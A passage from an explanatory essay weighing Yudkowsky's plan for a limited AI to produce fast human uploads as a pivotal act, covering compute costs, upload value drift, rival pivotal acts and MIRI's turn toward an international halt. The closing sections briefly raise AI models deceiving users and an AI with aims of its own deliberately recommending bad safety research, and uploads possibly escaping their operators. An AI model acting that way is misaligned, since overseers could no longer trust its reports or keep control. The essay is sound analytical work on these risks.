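Readers of the dialogue raised what seems a worse problem. Much human thinking takes minutes or days and involves lasting changes to synapses, so an argument based on quick reactions barely applies to it. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He said Yudkowsky thought this would make them useless for reducing existential risk. Dalrymple was less sure, because people might be able to break hard problems into pieces short enough for such minds. But he had stopped pursuing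 uploading, partly because he doubted that even uploads who could learn would save the world.

Amnesia would ruin Yudkowsky's version in particular, because fifty people would gain little from having a century if they couldn't build on what they had worked out the week before.

### The computing power for fifty fast uploads

According to the 2025 figures for a mouse, each simulated neuron needs 300,000 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, simulating one person in real time takes between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Simulating fifty people at 10,000 times real time takes 500,000 times as many. The last column of this table assumes a chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second.

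| Uploads | Calculations per second | Chips for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One person in real time | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 26 to 340 |
| Fifty people at 100 to 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 1.7 × 10²¹ | 130,000 to 1.7 million |
| Fifty people at 10,000 to 1 | 1.3 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²³ | 13 million to 170 million |

The memory needed depends on how many people are uploaded, not how fast they run. One brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, enough to fill 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. Running a brain in real time would fill the chips' memory but use little of their computing power.

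Running uploads faster also makes communication between chips harder. If a signal takes a millisecond to pass between two neurons, it has to arrive within 100 nanoseconds in an upload running at 10,000 times human speed. Light travels 30 metres in that time. Each upload would need between 260,000 and 3.4 million of the chips in the table, all close enough together to exchange signals within those 100 nanoseconds.

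The true requirement could be far higher, because these figures describe simplified neurons. One reader of the 2023 dialogue started from the hardware that ran GPT-4 and multiplied by 1,000 for the number of synapses, then by smaller factors for learning, complexity and bottlenecks. By this estimate, a single upload that could talk about as fast as GPT-4 would need 1.2 million Nvidia A100 chips, drawing 300 megawatts. Multiplying that power by 500,000 gives 150 terawatts, several times humanity's total energy use. Most of the factors were guesses, but nobody can rule them out without knowing which details of a neuron an upload can omit.

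A biological brain runs on about 20 watts. Hardware that efficient could run all fifty people at full speed on 10 megawatts, so the power bill need not be prohibitive, but nobody knows how to build such hardware. With present chips, the middle row of the table looks much more realistic. By Amdahl's law, it would still provide about half the benefit of full speed if 1% of the research has to wait on the outside world.

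### What the genie is supposed to add

Yudkowsky's answer to most of this is molecular nanotechnology, which could record the brain's receptors and ion channels as well as its wiring, and build nanocomputers to run the emulation. Sensors small enough to sit among the neurons of a living brain might also record activity that no microscope can reach. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is pessimistic about recording from a whole mouse brain, but names such "neural dust" as the one speculative exception.

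Less capable AI would help with some parts of the work more than others. Dalrymple thought that AI could most easily speed up image processing, as it already had, and then the modelling of neurons from connectome data. He thought the hardest part to speed up would be planning the manufacture of all those microscopes and maintaining them, which would take something close to superintelligence. Sandberg worried more about working out what a failed simulation is missing. An AI can check the code and the scan for errors, but if both are fine, someone has to think of a biological process that nobody has measured.

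The genie has to solve that problem too, without running simulated people to see what goes wrong. To get around this, a commenter in a forum discussion suggested that the AI build a nanotechnological system that uploads living tissue without damaging it. The system would practise on many kinds of tissue from outside the brain, or at most on very small brains, until it could upload tissue in general. The operators would then use the system, rather than the AI, on increasingly complex animals and finally on people.

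This suits a behaviorist genie because the genie never has to study a human mind. The operators could also test memory by teaching a mouse a maze, uploading it, and checking whether the copy remembers the route and can learn another. But practice on liver cells would teach the system nothing about how a synapse stores a memory, and tests on mice can't show whether a copied researcher will still be honest after a subjective decade. The commenter expected the resulting emulations to be inefficient and thought the hardware to run them would probably come too late.

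### Whether stronger AI would come first

A common objection to the plan is that by the time anyone has fast uploads, someone will already have AI beyond human ability, and that AI will improve itself out of control. The reasoning is that a computer that can run people very fast can also run other programs at least as capable as people. One reply is that a limited AI could design a nanofactory that makes the ultra-fast computers, so the hardware would not have to come from the wider industry. The person who offered this reply acknowledged that the limited AI would have to be very good at neuroscience, which may be harder than designing computers.

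The objection seems close to decisive against uploading by ordinary research. AI companies can buy any fast chip that brain researchers can buy, and they can train an AI on it without knowing how a neuron learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work and are not obviously more trustworthy. It finds most of their value in a scenario where a worldwide moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature and the emulations then somehow reduce existential risk a great deal. The article considers both unlikely, and its very simple estimate of the return on a $100 million investment is 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points) per billion dollars.

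Yudkowsky's scenario avoids part of the objection because only one project has the fast computers, but it assumes that the project also has a task AGI that nobody else can match. Anyone who can build an AI that masters cell biology, nanotechnology and chip design is already close to being able to build a dangerous one, and rivals may not be far behind. The project has to design the uploading process, test it on animals and put the uploads to work before rivals catch up. The computing may take only days at 10,000 to 1, but animal tests, such as teaching a mouse a maze, would still take as long as they do now.

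### Dangerous knowledge from unfinished uploads

Trying to build uploads could also bring dangerous AI closer. Arbital's example of a brain scan that leads to catastrophe involves neuromorphic AI, which is built from principles learned from brains without copying any one person. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* raises the same worry, but adds that researchers would probably emulate simple animals first, which would give society some warning.

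*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an article posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the worry into an argument against any attempt to emulate a whole human brain:

1. A true human upload would be very valuable. It would start with human values, could make itself more intelligent, and might then end the danger from unaligned AI.
2. Nobody will get there in one leap. Some parts and processes of the brain are much harder to study than others, so researchers will spend years able to emulate some of them and not the rest.
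3. Some of these partial emulations will be powerful. An upload that can think for days must include the brain's ways of learning, and researchers will probably have those before they have everything else.
4. AI developers will take whatever is powerful. A company called Flourish, with $500 million in funding, already employs a neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".
5. Ability is easier to copy than humanity. Where data run short, researchers will fill the gaps with machine learning, and it is easier to train a part to work well than to make it work as it does in a person.

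The article concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and that a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Secrecy would not help much, because the work is too large and takes too long for one isolated group.

The most detailed reply accepted this conclusion for projects that aim at true human uploads, but defended connectomics. It argued that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere and that scientists have studied small pieces of it for decades, so AI developers would learn little from a complete wiring diagram that they can't already find. The diagram would reveal more about the few thousand small groups of neurons behind innate human drives, which matter to anyone who wants an AI to have humane motives. At the present rate of about ten groups a year, describing three thousand would take researchers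 three centuries. The article itself gives this exception a little credence. In the discussion, its author remained wary of anyone who proposes to advance AI capabilities a little in order to advance alignment a lot, since funders have been bad at telling which of these proposals are good.

Another commenter proposed starting with emulations of flies and mice, each of which ordinary people could test. This commenter did not believe that an emulated mouse could become a runaway superintelligence. Someone replied that others could enlarge the copied mouse cortex and train it.

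The same commenter thought that leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from brain research. In the commenter's view, dangerous AI will arrive anyway unless governments ban AI research, and if they do ban it, nobody will be able to use the leaks. But leaks would do the most harm during a ban, because emulation research would then be a way of working on AGI under another name. Anyone who expects uploads to outdo existing AI must also believe that the brain has some ability that the companies' models lack. This last point seems right, and it makes the concern about leaks hard for supporters of uploading to dismiss.

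The argument applies less clearly to Yudkowsky's genie, because the danger comes mainly from many people working for years on partial results, whereas the genie would hand over a finished machine. The article grants that a project with a hypothetical atomic scanner could in principle copy a brain without understanding any of it, but treats this as unrealistic for a real project. Nanotechnology might provide that scanner. However, someone could also use a machine that copies whole brains to copy a piece of cortex, then enlarge and train it. The operators would have to guard the machine, and anything the genie had written down about how synapses learn, while the uploads were working.

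## What uploads would achieve, compared with other pivotal acts

Suppose fifty faithful uploads are running before anyone has built a dangerous AI. They still have to solve alignment before anyone builds one, and they have to remain people whom others would trust with the solution.

### Whether uploads would stay trustworthy

The main reason to trust an upload is that a faithful copy of a decent person already has good values, whereas the developers of an ordinary AI have to instill them. One advocate of uploading treats this as proof that alignment is possible in principle, arguing that someone could scan their own brain, run the copy faster, and have a more capable mind that still wants what they want.

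The advocate is confident that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original, so even an all-powerful upload would keep that person safe. A bolder claim is that the upload would want almost exactly what the original wanted. The advocate expects this to be true of some people but not others, and thinks the upload's goals would diverge from the original's unless the upload kept studying the original.

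The advocate grants one exception, that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane" would break its alignment, but expects any competent scheme to avoid this. Yudkowsky proposes the same speedup. His uploads would have one another for company, but nobody has spent a century with the same 49 companions. The longest human life on record is 122 years, so there is no evidence about what a mind is like after several centuries.

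People disagree about whether gradual change in the uploads' values would be a fault. The advocate points out that adults usually endorse the way their values have changed. A sceptic replied that this is unsurprising, because they judge the change by their new values, and guessed that only about 10% of this endorsement reflects changes the earlier self would have approved of. The operators could partly test this by saving a copy of each upload on the first day and restarting it occasionally to judge its older selves, but those older selves would have had centuries to learn how to persuade it.

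Copying errors could add a different kind of drift. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is fairly robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The rules for how synapses change seem more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and a small variation in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble the original at first and then diverge, much as people change under long-term drug use. This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky's version, which depends on very long runs. The advocate has also suggested running an upload for only twenty seconds at a time, to warn its original about reasoning they would soon regret. Such runs would be too short for drift, but also too short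 to produce a century of research.

### Power, and the choice of whom to upload

The operators would hold nearly all the power at first, because whoever owns the computers can pause, copy, edit or torture an upload, and outsiders might never find out. Some critics reject uploading for this reason and would rather enhance biological brains. Mistreatment is also a safety problem, because the advocate concedes that an upload forced to work constantly without reward might try to escape. The operators therefore must restrain the uploads enough to protect everyone else without giving them good reason to rebel.

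If the research succeeds, power moves to the uploads, who will understand superintelligence far better than anyone outside. The advocate would upload more than ten people, so that if one turned out to be a sociopath, the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Uploading fifty researchers would meet that condition and give reasonable protection against one bad choice of person, but not against a fault they all share. The same machine would scan all fifty, so a consistent error in how it models serotonin would also affect the uploads who are meant to enforce the norms.

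A critic worried about people "doing actively terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies", and about honest philosophical mistakes that nobody could later undo. The advocate proposed choosing the first uploads for philosophical competence. The critic replied that such a group would not represent humanity (it would contain far too many atheists, for example) and that many people would oppose the project for that reason. The critic also asked why the first uploads would bother to upload anyone else once they had power. The advocate promised to try to upload many "rationalists" (members of the online community around LessWrong) in the second batch, but this may not reassure people outside that community.

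Much of this disagreement depends on the alternative to uploading. The critic would rather pause AI for decades, and thought uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier". The advocate did not expect a very long pause to hold, because computing keeps getting cheaper, and would accept losing 10–20% of the future's potential to avoid extinction. Imperfect uploads look attractive to someone who expects AI to kill everyone otherwise, but are much harder to justify if governments can keep a pause going.

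### The case against investing in emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether uploads would be more trustworthy than AI. Developers can see much of what happens inside language models and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them than uploads. An upload might turn out "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has faced. Drugs and genetic variations already alter personality, and making an upload much smarter would be a larger change than either. Researchers also don't need uploads to study human values, because they can interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about values from human writing.

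These seem good reasons not to assume that uploads are safe. The comparison with AI is less convincing, because it assumes that work on aligning AI goes well, in which case nobody would need a pivotal act.

According to the memo, emulations on foreseeable hardware would also run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, a subjective century would take twenty years. At the memo's middle estimate of $40,000 an hour for each emulation, fifty of them would cost about $17.5 billion a year. The speed limit comes from the time thousands of present-day chips take to compute each step of the simulation and exchange the results, so Yudkowsky's nanocomputers might not be subject to it.

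Its estimate of the value of investing $100 million before AGI arrives has four steps:

1. The money would bring working emulations forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the earlier research.
2. Those nine days matter only if a global moratorium on AI would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready. If they take 12 months to build and the moratorium is equally likely to fail in any month that it reaches, the chance of this is at most 0.3/(*e* × 12), or 0.9%, where *e* is about 2.718. The memo uses 0.3%.
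3. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10% chance that politics permits a moratorium. Together these give 1%.
4. In that world, having emulations in time lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 by 0.10 gives a reduction in risk of three in a million. The two 10% figures are guesses, but raising both to 50% would still give only about 75 in a million. The estimate is low mainly because of the nine days. It is a serious argument against spending money on emulation now, but it has little bearing on a genie that could deliver finished uploads. The 10 percentage points in the last step are a large benefit, though far less than the 80-point change in Yudkowsky's card illustration.

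### Uploading beside the other acts

Yudkowsky's Arbital list of pivotal tasks for a limited AI includes uploading, preventing hostile superintelligence, and developing nanotechnology that lets the operators do one of the other tasks. It also includes enhancing human intelligence, which people might manage with or without an AI's help.

| Act | What the AI must do | Does it stop rival projects? | Does it help solve alignment? |
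|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading researchers | Copy brains faithfully and build fast computers for them | No | Yes, by giving researchers time |
| Preventing hostile superintelligence | Find and disable dangerous computing all over the world | Yes | Only by buying time |
| Enhancing human intelligence | Find safe ways to make people much smarter | No | Yes, once the enhanced people are at work |
| Nanotechnology | Design molecular machines for the operators to use | Only if they use it for prevention | Only if they use it for uploading or enhancement |

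Uploading has advantages for a limited AI. It can take place in a closed laboratory, whereas machines that search for computers have to operate throughout a complicated world. It also requires the AI only to copy minds, not to improve them. An AI that enhances intelligence probably has to understand how changes to a brain affect thought, which a behaviorist genie is not supposed to study. Enhancement may also be slow. One participant in a discussion of MIRI's strategy estimated that known genetic variants could raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points but an adult's by much less, and embryos take decades to become researchers.

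Uploading's weakness is in the third column. In 2018 Yudkowsky told the podcast host Sam Harris that the first AGI should perform a very narrow task that shuts down the arms race, according to MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. His example was installing off switches in all the world's GPUs (the chips that train most AI) and using them when somebody seemed to be building a system that was too intelligent. He reasoned that an AI narrow enough for its makers to understand could not defend them against an unrestrained superintelligence, so it had to stop anyone from building one.

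Uploading fails this test because even if the uploads solve alignment, a careless rival can ignore the solution. Somebody still has to stop that rival, perhaps the uploads themselves or an aligned AI they design. The advocate of uploading mentioned that a small team of early uploads might perform a pivotal act of its own.

How long the uploads would have is uncertain. Yudkowsky has described a best case in which only a few actors have AGI for between three months and two years. If 1% of the research has to wait on the outside world, the uploads would do about 25 years' worth of work in three months, or about 200 years' worth in two years. At five times human speed, they would do between 15 months' and ten years' worth. These figures assume the uploads are running from the first day.

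In comments from 2022, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI put fast emulations after the halt. The colleague distinguished the acute risk period, when someone could destroy the world by building an unaligned AI, from a stable period when nobody can. People could use the stable period to decide what they want from the long-term future. Philosophers who have proposed such a "long reflection" expect it to take a very long time, but the colleague thought that fast emulations could finish it in a few years of outside time without making it less thorough. Uploads seem to fit more naturally in this period, because the operators could run them slowly, test them properly and let other people check their work, but uploading would then no longer be the pivotal act.

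### Whether one group should act alone

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to planning any pivotal act by a single institution. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that a laboratory known to be planning to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its competitors into racing against it. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate other people's property and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would steal the AI.

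Critch preferred that many states and companies make the change together. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable machines that seem to be running rogue AI. One country might design the devices while others installed them. He thought a gradual, shared process would be safer and cause less alarm, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

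Yudkowsky replied that this only sounded less frightening because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. His reply is a fair objection to the example, which would need something close to a world government, but a weaker answer to Critch's point about how competitors react to a laboratory with such plans.

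Uploading volunteers doesn't damage anyone's property, so part of the objection doesn't apply. It would still alarm competitors, who would have good reason to fear fifty people doing centuries of research in a month under one laboratory's control. An international project could upload researchers chosen by several countries, which would also make the group more representative. But countries that trusted each other enough to do this might be able to agree to stop building dangerous AI, which would make the uploads much less urgent.

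### From a limited AI to an international halt

By June 2022 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about using any AI for a pivotal act. He argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do and that would stop others from destroying the world. In his view, an AI able to build nanotechnology is powerful enough that a mistake kills everyone, even if its operators have authorized the work. The Task AGI that builds the uploads is such an AI, so its makers have to align it correctly on the first attempt, without the uploads' help.

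Yudkowsky still did not think alignment was impossible. He believed people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Uploading would give researchers the hundred years, but they could not try again if a superintelligence killed everyone. They could experiment on weaker systems, but he expected many of the problems to appear only in stronger ones.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and its 2024 strategy update puts policy and public communication ahead of research. This is partly because MIRI's staff had lost hope of a technical solution in time, and partly because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than the staff expected. The update cites Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by treaty. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as halting frontier AI for long enough to find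 "some realistic path forward".

Uploading remained one such path. The strategy update reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, thought humanity should enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, before attempting alignment, and let the smarter people work on it. Soares suggested that researchers give up building AGI from scratch and pursue brain emulation or enhancement instead. In this plan, governments stop the rival projects and people develop uploading by ordinary research, without a Task AGI.

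Yudkowsky also no longer believed that civilization as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. That is a problem for the original fifty, who would be faster but no smarter. But a small group chosen for its judgement might avoid some of the failings of academic bureaucracy. A critic thought MIRI was probably overconfident about how hard alignment is, as it had once been about how quickly it could solve the problem itself. If the critic is right, ordinary researchers with more time might be enough.

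The call for a halt has since broadened. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also discussed an international agreement on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI* (2026). Such a ban might give uploading the decades it needs, but it would also restrict the computers that uploads run on. A treaty would have to permit large machines for emulating brains while preventing anyone from training an AI on them.

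### AI researchers in place of uploads

AI systems might do the research that Yudkowsky wanted uploads for, and would be far cheaper to run. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo concludes that emulations are worth having only for work that specifically needs a human.

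AI seems most likely to replace uploads on problems where uploads would help least. If people can measure a failure, such as how often a model deceives its users, AI agents could try many remedies and keep the ones that work. Uploads would help less with such problems because they would have to wait for the same experiments.

Judging which research is worth pursuing may be harder to hand over to AI, because it may take years to learn whether a line of research was any good.

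The case for human uploads therefore seems stronger for judging research than for doing it. AI agents might produce proposals faster than people could assess them, and fast uploads could keep up. Uploads would make mistakes too, but a faithful copy of a trusted researcher would have much less reason to recommend bad safety research deliberately than an AI with aims of its own. Any advantage humans have here would matter only if it lasted until someone could make uploads. An AI that can invent a working brain scanner would presumably also be good at choosing between research ideas, though its operators might still not trust its choices.
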